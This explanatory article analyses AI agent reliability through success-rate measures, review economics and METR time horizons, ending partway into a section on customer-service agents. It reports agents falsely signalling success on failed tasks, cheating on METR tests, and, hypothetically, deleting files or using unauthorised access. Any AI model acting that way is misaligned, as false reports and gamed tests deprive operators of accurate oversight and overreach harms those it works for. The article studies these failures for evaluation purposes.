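# AI agent success rates and the reliability needed to work without oversight

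## Success rates, failure costs and checking costs

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop and equips with tools, such as a web browser, a code editor or access to a company's records. The model chooses an action, the software carries it out, and the model reads the result before choosing again. Companies use agents to answer customers and change code, and researchers use them to run experiments and look for proofs.

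Testers often summarise an agent's ability as a time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of measurements by the research organisation METR, defines this as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the agent is predicted to succeed at a given rate. The prediction comes from a curve fitted to test results. People usually quote the 50% time horizon.

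A 50% success rate can be enough for an agent to work alone where failures do little harm, or where a person or a program can catch them easily. It is far too low where failures do serious harm and nobody notices them. One of the main researchers behind the time-horizon work made the same point for METR in January 2026, writing that a 50% time horizon does not mean that people can delegate tasks shorter than that, because some tasks need a success rate of 98% or more before automating them is worthwhile.

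An agent's success rate is the share of attempts, or of tasks, in which it meets a stated criterion. An agent that handles refund requests can illustrate the other terms. In unattended use, the agent issues the refund before anyone has looked at it. Under review, a clerk checks the proposed refund before it takes effect. An intervention is when the clerk steps in partway through, for example to give the agent the right order number. An undetected failure is an error that everyone accepts as correct, such as a refund to the wrong customer.

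### Success over attempts and success over tasks

Two very different agents can both score about 50% if a tester tries each task once. One agent succeeds half the time on every task, while the other always succeeds on half of the tasks and never on the rest.

Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, give each task its own probability of success for a given agent and average these probabilities, weighted by how often each task comes up. In their example, the agent succeeds 20% of the time on a task that makes up three quarters of the work, and 80% of the time on a task that makes up the other quarter. Its overall success rate is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8, or 35%. If the two shares were swapped, the same agent would score 65%. Repeating the tests makes the figure for those tasks more precise, but it cannot correct a mix of tasks that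 differs from the real work.

Repeating the same task does show the difference between the two agents, and testers report the results with two measures. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. Pass@k comes from code generation, where automatic tests can identify an attempt that works. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of simulated customer service, introduced pass^k for work that has to be done correctly every time.

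For a task with success probability p and independent attempts, the formulas are short:

- pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k
- pass^k = p^k

An agent that succeeds on each independent attempt with probability p = 50% has a 99.6% chance of succeeding at least once in k = 8 attempts (pass@8), but only a 0.4% chance of succeeding in all eight (pass^8).

Testers do not know p, so they estimate from recorded attempts. Suppose an agent succeeds in six of eight attempts. Those eight attempts form 28 pairs, of which 15 consist of two successes and 27 contain at least one. The estimate of pass^2 is therefore 15/28, or 54%, and that of pass@2 is 27/28, or 96%. These estimates treat attempts as interchangeable, which *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out is valid when earlier attempts leave the outside world unchanged for later ones. A tester can reset the database between attempts, but if a company's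 agent has already paid the wrong customer, a later success does not reverse the payment, so a high pass@k is of little use to the company.

METR estimated GPT-5's 50% time horizon at about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on around a third, failed every time on around a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeds half the time on the mixed third, its average success rate is still 50%, but pass@8 is now about 67%, because repeated attempts don't help on the tasks that always fail. Pass^8 is now about 33%, because the tasks that always succeed still succeed on all eight attempts.

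"Every time" needs some caution, because METR usually runs each task six times. An agent with a true success rate of 90% on a task would pass all six runs 53% of the time, so some tasks in the successful third may well have a true failure rate of one in ten.

Two models with nearly the same average can also be at opposite ends of this range. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, gave models 507 simulated business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim, and ran each task 20 times. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 58.3% of attempts and Moonshot AI's Kimi-K3 in 57.4%. Astra passed 231 tasks in all 20 attempts and failed 147 every time. Kimi-K3 passed only 68 tasks every time, but failed only 31 every time. Kimi-K3 is the better choice for somebody who can easily recognise a good result and discard the others. Astra is clearly better for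 unattended use, provided that the operator knows which 231 tasks it passes every time.

The same split appears in a much smaller test. *Bank-World* (2026) reports results for 25 banking tasks, each attempted eight times, in one of its settings. A Claude Opus model passed six tasks all eight times and never passed eight others. A Gemini model did not pass any task all eight times, and it never passed six of them. With only 25 tasks, the exact percentages mean little. The share of tasks passed all eight times can also be used to forecast eight new attempts only if attempts are independent and the set-up stays the same.

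### The break-even success rate

Whether a success rate is good enough depends on money, or on whatever else the operator values. In a simple model, let p be the share of attempts that succeed, V the value of a success, L the loss from an undetected failure, and c the cost of running the agent once. Assume for now that nobody checks the agent's work and that the task would otherwise be left undone.

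On average, one attempt is then worth pV − (1 − p)L − c. Setting this above zero and collecting the terms in p gives the condition for unattended use to pay:

p > (L + c) / (V + L)

The right-hand side is the break-even success rate. If running the agent costs nothing, this rate depends only on the ratio of L to V. Suppose V = 100. If a failure costs nothing, any success rate above zero is enough. If a failure costs as much as a success earns, the agent must succeed more than 50% of the time. The break-even rate rises to 90% if a failure costs nine times what a success earns (L = 900), and to 99% if it costs 99 times as much (L = 9,900). The 98% that the METR author mentions corresponds to a failure costing 49 times the value of a success.

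A running cost raises the success rate an agent needs, even when its failures are harmless. With L = 0 and c = 20, the agent has to succeed more than 20% of the time. At a 50% success rate, each success costs an average of 40, because the operator also pays for the failed attempts.

The model treats every failure as undetected, and failed runs do often resemble successful ones. Li and colleagues examined 79,853 failed attempts by 12 models. In 81% of these attempts, the agent had finished normally after using a tool that changes records, and in 67% the last tool response also contained no explicit error. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) looked at agents on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated personal apps. Agents that explicitly signal when they are done had signalled success in 75.8% of their failures.

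Asking a second language model to read the record and judge the outcome did not solve this problem. On AppWorld, the best such judge scored 0.54 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 means separating successes from failures perfectly. An operator who does not check the state of the records should therefore assume that most failures will go undetected.

### Adding review

Now let a person review each result at a cost r, and let the review catch a share d of the failures. A failure that the reviewer catches earns nothing and does no damage. Only the share 1 − d gets through, so the average loss from a failure falls from L to (1 − d)L. If the reviewer never rejects a good result by mistake, the break-even rate becomes:

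p > ((1 − d)L + c + r) / (V + (1 − d)L)

With L = 900, d = 0.9, r = 10 and no running cost, this is 100/190. The success rate an agent needs to be worth using falls from 90% to about 53%, on a task where a failure costs nine times what a success earns.

Reviewing one more result costs r and avoids an expected loss of (1 − p)dL, so review is worth doing as long as the failure rate, 1 − p, is above r/(dL). For L = 900, that threshold is 10/810, or about 1.2%. An agent that succeeds 95% of the time on this task passes the 90% test for unattended use, but it earns 80.5 per attempt with review and only 50 without it.

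The following table applies both calculations to the four losses, with V = 100, c = 0, d = 0.9 and r = 10.

| Loss from an undetected failure | Unattended use pays above | Use with review pays above | Review is worth its cost up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 10% | never |
| 100 | 50% | 18% | 88.9% |
| 900 | 90% | 53% | 98.8% |
| 9,900 | 99% | 92% | 99.9% |

Where failures are harmless, review adds expense without any benefit. In the last row, the required success rate is still 92% even when a reviewer catches nine failures in ten, because the one that gets through does so much damage. A better reviewer would help more than a better agent there, since raising d from 0.9 to 0.99 lowers the required rate to about 55%.

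These figures treat d as fixed, but in practice it depends on how long the reviewer looks. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, models checking as a search in which the chance of finding an existing error rises with time spent, quickly at first and then more slowly. In its worked example, finding an error takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten, and an error that escapes takes up 600 minutes later. Checking is then worthwhile only if more than 0.85% of the agent's drafts contain an error.

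In the model, as long as the agent's error rate is above that 0.85%, a worker who checks for the optimal time lets errors through at a rate of 0.85%. A better agent needs less checking, so the work goes faster, but the finished product contains as many errors as before. Quality improves only when checking or repairs become cheaper, when an escaped error becomes more costly, or when the agent becomes so good that checking stops. The exact result depends on Lijo's assumptions, including that a draft contains at most one error that matters and that the worker knows the true error rate.

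Workers may not know an AI agent's error rate. Lijo tested the effect of understating it by having one AI model review briefs drafted by another. When the instructions understated the drafter's error rate by a factor of ten, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when the instructions were accurate. The experiment included no human reviewers, so it did not measure how often they catch errors.

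Review is also limited by the number of hours in a day, which per-task formulas can't show. *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* (2026) works through an example in which the operator has set a maximum expected loss per year. The agent stays within that maximum without any review up to about 411 cases a day. With 600 reviews a day that catch 85% of failures in the cases reviewed, the limit rises to about 921 cases. Beyond that, reviewers see a smaller and smaller share of the work, so d falls even if they are as careful as before. At 1,644 cases a day, the operator would need 1,451 reviews.

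Small changes in the assumed quality of human review can matter as much as the quality of the agent. In the simulations in *READY or Not* (2026), lowering the assumed success rate of human review from 90% to 80% raised the average share of cases sent to a person by 23 percentage points. At 80%, 311 of the 496 policies for dividing work between agent and human sent every case to review.

### When a person redoes the failures

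Often the alternative to the agent is a person who would do the task anyway. Suppose that a reviewer always recognises a failure, and that a person then redoes the task at cost h. With the agent, the average cost is c + r + (1 − p)h. Without it, the cost is h. The agent saves money when:

c + r < p × h

The loss L drops out because checking catches every failure, leaving the cost of checking compared with the cost of doing the work. If checking costs a quarter as much as the work and the agent itself is almost free, the break-even success rate is 25%.

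OpenAI published this calculation with real figures in *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). The paper collected tasks from experienced professionals in 44 occupations, including law, nursing and industrial engineering. Experts in the same occupation then compared the AI's work with a human professional's, without knowing which was which. The cost analysis uses 220 of these tasks. On average, a professional took 404 minutes to complete a task, at a cost of $361, and a reviewer took 109 minutes to assess the AI's version, at a cost of $86.

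The analysis counts an output as a success only if the reviewer rates it better than the human version, which is a strict criterion, since an output of equal quality would usually do. If the output falls short, the professional does the whole task from scratch. On those figures review alone requires a success rate of 86/361, or about 24%, before the model saves any money, and 109/404, or 27%, before it saves time. The results for the four OpenAI models fall on either side of that line:

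| Model | Rated better than the human | Saving in cost, no review | Saving in cost, one try, then redo | Saving in cost, repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 5,172× | 0.90× | 0.53× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1,265× | 1.06× | 1.22× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 480× | 1.13× | 1.47× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 474× | 1.18× | 1.63× |

A figure below 1 means that using the model costs more than not using it. The column without review compares only the price of running the model with a professional's wage. That comparison is misleading, because the model with the largest apparent saving is the only one that raises costs once somebody has to read its output. GPT-5, which beat the professional in well under half of the comparisons, still lowers the cost of the work by about 15%.

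The last column is open to some doubt because it assumes that the expert keeps asking for new versions until one is good enough, and that every version has the same chance of success. METR's breakdown for GPT-5 suggests that the second assumption is wrong, at least for software tasks. Where a model always fails, each new version requires another review without producing usable work. Patwardhan and colleagues point out an error in the opposite direction, since a professional would correct the instructions after each failure and would review faster with practice.

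The analysis dates from 2025 and its success rates are out of date, but review still costs money. At a success rate of 80%, the same $361 and $86 would give a saving of about 2.3×. Lijo calculates from GPT-5's figures that even a model that never failed could do the work at most 3.6 times as fast as the unaided professional, because the expert would still spend 109 minutes reading each output. An organisation can exceed that limit only by making reviews faster or doing less of them.

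How much time an AI tool saves once its work has been checked depends on the task. *The Checking Problem* (2026), on the use of AI in regulated firms, compares two kinds of task. Copying fields out of a document takes time, but checking them against the document is quick, so a tool saves time even if a person checks every result. Checking a judgement means thinking through nearly everything the original decision required, so the tool saves little time. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that firms will have a growing incentive to use unverified results, because running an agent is getting cheaper while expert checking is not.

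It is also generous to assume that the person who redoes the task always gets it right. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification Under AI*, instead count the final result as right if the AI succeeds, or if the AI fails, the worker notices and the worker's own attempt succeeds. In their example, the AI succeeds 65% of the time and the worker 75%, so using the AI without checking lowers the success rate by ten percentage points. To get back to 75%, the worker has to catch 38% of the AI's errors. A worker who catches 90% of them raises the success rate to about 89%, higher than either achieves alone.

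The model also separates the worker who does the checking from the institution that bears the loss. In the illustration, the worker loses 6 from a failure and the institution loses 12. A worker can therefore act sensibly in their own interest by checking little or nothing, and leave the institution worse off than it was without AI. Because the worker gains or loses the same amount on each task handed over, their best choice is to hand over all of them or none, and a small difference in checking skill can change which is better.

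### What these formulas leave out

The first formula compared the agent with leaving the task undone. If a person would otherwise do the task, and would also sometimes fail unnoticed, the agent's success rate can be at most (h − c)/(V + L) below the person's, where h is the cost of having the person do it. With V = 100, L = 900, h = 50 and c = 0, that is five percentage points. If the person succeeds 98% of the time, the agent must succeed at least 93% of the time.

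Reviewers also reject good work. If the reviewer in the earlier example rejects 20% of the good results and the operator gets nothing for them, the required success rate rises from 53% to 59%.

A single average for L can hide rare disasters. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their cost analysis leaves out catastrophic mistakes. They did have experts grade the GPT-5 outputs that lost to the professional's work, and the most common verdict was "acceptable but weaker". About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", and about 3% were "catastrophic", a category that included giving a wrong diagnosis or recommending fraud. GPT-5 lost at most 61% of the comparisons, so catastrophic outputs made up no more than about 2% of the total. If one output in fifty does $18,000 of damage, unattended use loses an average of $360 per task, almost exactly what the professional would have cost.

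The operator does not know p, and learning it takes many trials if failures are rare. To be 95% confident that the success rate is above 90%, a tester needs 29 successes in a row. At the same confidence, a rate above 95% takes 59 and a rate above 99% takes about 300. In Lijo's example, where the threshold is 0.85% errors, the worker needs 352 clean drafts of the same kind of task before they can stop checking. An average success rate over many kinds of task is of limited use for deciding when to stop checking. With V = 100 and L = 900, an operator who gave every task to an agent like GPT-5 in METR's breakdown would lose an average of 400 per task. An operator who could pick out the third of tasks on which the agent always succeeds would earn 100 on each of those.

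Finally, the formulas assume that only failures do harm. An agent can also do damage while completing its task, for instance by deleting files that were in its way or using access nobody gave it. If such out-of-scope actions occur in a share x of attempts, whether or not the task succeeds, and cost the operator E each time, the break-even rate for unattended use becomes (L + c + xE)/(V + L). Once xE is greater than V, this rate is above 100%, so the agent is not worth running unattended at any success rate. With V = 100, that is the case for an agent that causes 20,000 of damage in one attempt out of a hundred.

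## One model's time horizon at 50%, 80% and 99%

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, has a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% time horizon of about 70 minutes. Nobody has measured its 99% time horizon, and reasonable ways of estimating it give anything from a few seconds to about ten minutes. These figures all describe the same agent on the same tasks, so how much work it could do unattended depends heavily on the success rate the work needs.

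### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the method for METR in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They put together 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person a few seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. Writing a script that converts data from one format to another takes about an hour. One of the longer tasks, at about eight hours, is to write code for a graphics processor that speeds up a program for testing trading strategies.

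METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks and times them. They have about five years of relevant experience on average, and they generally get the same instructions and tools as the agent. The length of a task is the geometric mean of their successful times, which gives a very slow attempt less influence than an ordinary average would. If METR has no successful timed attempt, a researcher estimates the length.

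Each agent then attempts every task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. For tasks scored between 0 and 1, METR sets a threshold for success. Reviewers also check runs in which the agent may have cheated and rescore them if necessary.

Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the agent's success rate plotted against the logarithm of task length. The curve has the formula:

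success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the 50% time horizon, and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives one half. METR looks for the values of h and β that make the recorded passes and fails most probable, and gives less weight to each task that belongs to a large family of similar ones. Rearranging the formula gives the horizon for any success rate p:

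horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

So the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), and no separate measurement goes into it. Both horizons come from the same curve.

METR (2026), in a March analysis of how its modelling choices affect the results, put the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 at 11 hours and 59 minutes. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a reference page that reproduces values from METR's data file as of October 2026, lists 12.0 hours at 50% and about 70 minutes at 80%. The 80% figure fits METR's March analysis, where the model's 80% horizon almost doubled to just over two hours in one test, so it must have started a little above one hour.

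From these two values, β is about 0.6. Each doubling of task length then cuts the odds of success by about a third.

### Why METR reports the 50% horizon

In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, the philosopher Toby Ord explains that METR focuses on the 50% horizon because it is easier to estimate reliably. The logistic curve is steepest at its midpoint, so a small error in the success rate there corresponds to a small error in task length. Near the top, the curve is almost flat, so the same error corresponds to a much larger error in task length.

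For Opus 4.6, lowering the required success rate from 50% to 49% lengthens the time horizon by 7%. Lowering it from 80% to 79% lengthens the horizon by 11%, and lowering it from 99% to 98% more than triples it. A success rate measured on a few hundred tasks can easily be off by one percentage point, which near 99% is enough to change the estimated horizon more than threefold.

METR did not choose 50% as a standard for delegation, and Thomas Kwa warned against reading it that way in a January 2026 note for METR. He describes even the 80% horizon as something of an afterthought, added to check that the trend held. Kwa also rejects the idea that an agent with a 12-hour horizon can work alone for 12 hours. The 12 hours are the time a person would need, and agents are usually much faster on the tasks they solve.

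The 50% horizon is more stable than the horizons at higher success rates, but it is still uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 60.6 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set and METR had little evidence of its upper limit. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that David Rein of METR told people to take the warnings about noise literally.

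Better results on short tasks can also lower the 50% horizon estimated from the curve. METR recalculated the horizons for Opus 4.6, counting every failure on a task shorter than 15 minutes as a success. This hypothetical model did at least as well as the real one on every task, but its 50% horizon was 9 hours instead of 12. Its 80% horizon rose to over two hours.

A logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks. When a model fails a few of them anyway, the curve can fit those failures only by becoming flatter overall. A flatter curve reaches 80% at a shorter task length and 50% at a longer one. Part of the gap between the 80% horizon of 70 minutes and the 50% horizon of 12 hours therefore comes from a few failures on easy tasks.

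METR tried about a dozen other ways of drawing the curve. For recent models, the reasonable ones lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. When METR left out the tasks it had published, the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 fell to 7 hours and 11 minutes, mainly because the model had done very well on a handful of public machine-learning tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on any of them.

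### Three ways to estimate the 99% horizon

The simplest way to estimate the 99% horizon is to extend METR's curve. With a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of 70 minutes, the curve gives a 99% horizon of 19 seconds. At 98%, the success rate Kwa mentions for some work, the horizon is about one minute.

These numbers depend almost entirely on the slope, which METR knows only roughly. The confidence interval for the 80% horizon runs from 27 to 170 minutes. If the 50% horizon stayed at 12 hours, the lower end would give a 99% horizon of less than a second, and the upper end would give about six minutes. METR found that its predictions for unseen tasks improved when it gave every model the same slope, which suggests that much of the difference in slope between models is noise. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were roughly a fifth as long as 50% horizons. If that ratio held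 for Opus 4.6, its 99% horizon would be about three and a half minutes.

The same calculation for other recent models gives a different ranking from the headlines. The first two columns of figures come from Metavert's copy of METR's data, and the last comes from extending each curve to 99%.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 99% horizon, extrapolated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 46 seconds |
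| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 1.4 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 19 seconds |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes | 3.1 minutes |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes | 45 seconds |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours | 3.4 minutes |

Opus 4.6 has nearly twice the 50% horizon of Gemini 3.1 Pro, but a shorter 80% horizon and by far the shortest extrapolated 99% horizon of the six models. The intervals around the 80% values overlap, so this is weak evidence that Gemini is more reliable. Still, a buyer can't use the 50% ranking to choose an agent for work that needs a high success rate.

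A second estimate starts from an idea about how agents fail. In Ord's original model, an agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, however long it has already been working. Success then decays like a radioactive substance, and the 50% horizon is its half-life:

success rate = 2^(−t/h)

An agent succeeds 25% of the time on a task twice as long as its 50% horizon, because it has to get through two half-lives. The 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is 0.0145 times, or about a seventieth. Opus 4.6 has a 12-hour half-life, so its 99% horizon is about ten minutes, more than 30 times the logistic estimate.

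However, a constant failure rate cannot fit both METR's 50% and 80% horizons for Opus 4.6. Calculating from the 50% horizon gives an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 52 minutes, while METR's curve gives 70 minutes. Calculating from METR's 80% horizon instead gives a half-life of only 3.6 hours and a 99% horizon of about three minutes.

Hamilton (2026) tested whether the failure rate stays constant across METR's data. He fitted a Weibull distribution, which engineers and doctors use to model how long machines and patients survive. It adds one number, the shape k, to Ord's model:

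success rate = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

If k is 1, the failure rate is constant, as in Ord's model. If k is above 1, failure becomes more likely as the task goes on, as with a car part that wears out. If k is below 1, the risk of failure is highest at the start and falls the longer the agent works without failing.

Hamilton found that k was below 1 for every model he tested, and between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones. The human experts' k was about 0.37. Newer models had a lower failure rate overall, but their k was not clearly closer to the human value.

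Ord accepted the result in February 2026 and withdrew his assumption of a constant rate. He concluded that agents do better than he had predicted on tasks longer than their 50% horizon, and worse on shorter ones. Only the finding about shorter tasks matters for unattended use, because people would not leave an agent alone with tasks it fails most of the time.

The table compares the estimates for Opus 4.6. It includes the Weibull model twice, once with k = 0.6, which Ord says the models cluster around, and once with k = 0.49, which is needed to pass through both of METR's values.

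| Model of failure | 80% horizon | 98% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, through both values | 70 minutes | 1 minute | 19 seconds |
| Constant failure rate, from the 50% value | 3 hours 52 minutes | 21 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Weibull with k = 0.6, from the 50% value | 1 hour 49 minutes | 2 minutes | 37 seconds |
| Weibull with k = 0.49, through both values | 70 minutes | 30 seconds | 7 seconds |

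The data do not show which curve is right. Hamilton compared the logistic and Weibull curves for 14 language models, and each fitted better for seven of them. The two curves give almost the same horizons for success rates between 20% and 80%, but Ord reports that the Weibull curve's 99% horizon is a twentieth of the logistic one. This gap is larger than the one in the table because Hamilton fitted each curve to all the results, while the table's curves are forced through the same two points. Hamilton estimates that telling the curves apart at failure rates around 0.01% would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks.

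A k below 1 also has more than one explanation. Hamilton suggests that agents may get better at overcoming problems as they go. But METR's data compare success on short and long tasks and do not record when each run went wrong. If an agent has a high failure rate on half of the tasks and a low one on the other half, and neither rate changes during a run, it will fail most of the hard tasks early. The runs still going after an hour will then mostly be on easy tasks, so the average failure rate falls even though no run has become safer. GPT-5's split between tasks it always passed and tasks it always failed makes this explanation plausible.

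A long period without trouble therefore justifies an operator's greater trust in an agent only if the individual run has become safer.

### Why nobody has measured a 99% horizon

Measuring a low failure rate takes many trials. If an agent's true failure rate is q, the chance that it passes n independent trials in a row is (1 − q)^n, which is close to e^(−qn) when q is small. This chance falls to 5% when qn is about 3. An agent with no failures in n trials therefore has a failure rate below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

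The rule explains why a tester needs 300 successes in a row to show a success rate above 99%. In his note for METR, Kwa also writes that measuring 99% horizons would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths. If each band covered one doubling of task length, the range from one minute to about 17 hours would have ten bands and need 3,000 tasks. METR's current set has 228 tasks, ranging from one second to more than 20 hours.

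Even 300 tasks is a small sample for this purpose. An agent that succeeds 99% of the time would average three failures in 300 tasks, and has only a 5% chance of having none. To have a good chance of passing the test, an agent has to be considerably more reliable than 99%. At a true success rate of 99.9%, it would complete all 300 tasks about 74% of the time. If it fails once, the upper limit on its failure rate rises to 1.6%, and the tester needs about 470 tasks in total, with no further failures, to bring the limit back to 1%.

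Running 50 tasks six times each is no substitute for running 300 different tasks. If an agent always passes a task, a second run adds very little information about how it will do on other tasks. Kwa asks for diverse and realistic tasks because a narrow set could leave out the kind of task the agent fails in real use.

Faulty tasks cause a separate problem. Suppose 2% of the tasks in a band are impossible to pass because of a mistake in the instructions or the scoring program. A perfect agent would score 98%, and its measured 99% horizon would be zero. Kwa's condition is that the share of faulty tasks must be far below 1%. In a band of 300 tasks, three faulty ones would account for every failure that a 99% success rate allows, but they would hardly change the 50% horizon.

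The task lengths are also uncertain. METR estimates that 80% of experts' individual timed attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four. Where success rates are high, failures on a few difficult tasks mislabelled as short look like failures on easy work. METR's analysis suggests that correcting for this noise might raise 80% horizons by about 20%, though METR can't rule out anything from no change to a 50% increase.

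If the logistic estimate is right, measuring a 99% horizon would also require tasks of about 20 seconds, and it is hard to time people reliably on tasks that short. METR has 66 of them, and each takes a single step, such as answering a multiple-choice question about which file probably contains a password. Kwa and colleagues say that tasks of under a minute test knowledge and do not require the model to act as an agent, so a 20-second horizon wouldn't describe agent work.

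A 99% horizon may also not exist. Every curve so far assumes that success approaches 100% as tasks get shorter. METR also tried a curve with a ceiling of 99.5%, inspired by research in which people fail trivial tasks between once in 100 and once in 200 attempts. If an agent fails 2% of the time for reasons unrelated to length, such as misreading an instruction, no task is short enough for it to succeed 99% of the time, and cutting the work into smaller pieces would not get an operator to 99%.

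### Measurements since May 2026

METR has had increasing difficulty measuring newer models, even at 50%. In January, METR (2026) raised the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but only five of those had measured human times. On 8 May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its page and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. By early October, it had not added any more horizons.

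Cheating made the time horizon harder to measure. According to Metavert's account of a June METR report, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a 50% horizon of about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, about 71 hours if METR excluded those runs, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement. The first figure is the relevant one for unattended use, because an agent that finds a way around the test has not done the work.

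METR's update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) reports that public models are quickly getting better at work that matters for AI research, and that these abilities are becoming harder to measure.

The 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, and METR expects horizons at high success rates to follow a similar trend. According to the fit that Metavert quotes, the 50% horizon doubles about every 129 days. At that rate, the 99% horizon would reach an hour in about 11 months if it is ten minutes now, but in 2.7 years if it is 19 seconds. Uncertainty about the curve therefore changes the estimate by nearly two years.

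### The dispute over the 50% bar

After the Mythos result, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, wrote about METR's chart in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*. He calls 50% an arbitrary and low bar, and argues that a chart based on it does not address reliability at all. He points out that if the bar were 80% or 95%, the model would still have plenty of room to improve on METR's existing tasks, and that there are no data for 95% or 99%.

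Marcus is right that a 50% horizon alone gives no information about high success rates. The order of two models can reverse between 50% and 80%, as it does for Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. But his stronger claim goes too far, because the curves do give information about reliability on tasks of a fixed length. For one-hour tasks, METR's values imply a success rate of about 77% for Opus 4.5, 81% for Opus 4.6 and 91% for the early version of Mythos Preview. The implied failure rate fell from about 23% to 9% between the first and last of these models, which were released about five months apart. Kwa and colleagues also attribute the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and better recovery from mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use.

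A 9% failure rate is still far too high for the tasks Kwa's 98% refers to, where reliability is critical and results are hard to check. On the logistic curve, the early Mythos Preview reaches 98% success on tasks of about eight minutes, while its 50% horizon is more than 17 hours. Marcus and Kwa largely agree on what a 50% horizon can't show. They disagree about whether the trend is informative, and the improvement on one-hour tasks supports Kwa.

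Others have replied to critics of the 50% bar that people also fail METR's tasks. In the largest part of the original set, where tasks take from one minute to about 30 hours, human experts succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts (51%). If skilled people fail this often, requiring an agent to succeed 80% or 99% of the time on long tasks could make it look worse than the people it would replace.

Hamilton's results give this argument some support. With the human k of 0.37, a person who matched Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon at 50% would have an 80% horizon of 34 minutes, half the model's. But the same curve would give that person a 99% horizon of about half a second, and skilled programmers can surely do longer tasks than that with 99% reliability. Either the Weibull curve does not hold for very short tasks, or the recorded human failures reflect something other than the ability to do the work.

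Kwa's explanation supports the second possibility. He says the experts often failed for irrelevant reasons, which is why METR leaves out their failed attempts when it calculates task lengths. Leaving them out makes the tasks look shorter. If somebody works for six hours without finishing, that is evidence that the task takes more than six hours, and counting the attempt would raise both the estimated task lengths and the agents' horizons. To that extent, METR's method does understate the agents' horizons.

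Other features of the method favour the models. The experts METR hires do not know the projects they work on. When Kwa and colleagues compared outside contractors with the people who maintained the code, on a small set of METR's own software problems, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. If the same ratio applied to the whole set, work that takes a contractor 12 hours would take a maintainer between 40 minutes and 2.4 hours.

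Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that the sample of experts is very small and biased, and that many of the tasks are unrealistic. Very few of the tasks punish mistakes, a difference from real work that he takes from METR's own paper and that is especially important for unattended use. METR gives full marks to an agent that breaks something, notices and repairs it, but in a company the mistake might have affected customers before the repair. Success may also be lower on less artificial work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates a 46% success rate for its agents on internal research tasks of two to four hours.

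Comparing agents with people helps in choosing who should do a task, but it does not make a low success rate acceptable. In the earlier example, a success is worth 100 and an undetected failure loses 900. If all errors go undetected, a person who succeeds 51% of the time would lose an average of 390 per attempt and an agent that succeeds 50% of the time would lose 400, so neither should do the task without review.

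The kind of failure matters as well as the number. An expert who gives up or runs out of time usually leaves no wrong result for anyone to accept, so the loss is mostly the time spent. An agent that submits a wrong answer and reports that it has finished can cause the full loss of 900. METR's pass-or-fail scoring counts both outcomes as failures, so we can't tell from the 272 failed human attempts how often a person would have done equal damage.

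## Customer-service agents that repeat the same task

An agent that issues refunds and changes bookings works without review because its actions take effect during the conversation with the customer. It gets one attempt per customer and receives similar requests every day. If it handles a common request correctly 90% of the time and receives that request 30 times a day, it averages three mistakes a day and has a day without mistakes about once every 24 days.

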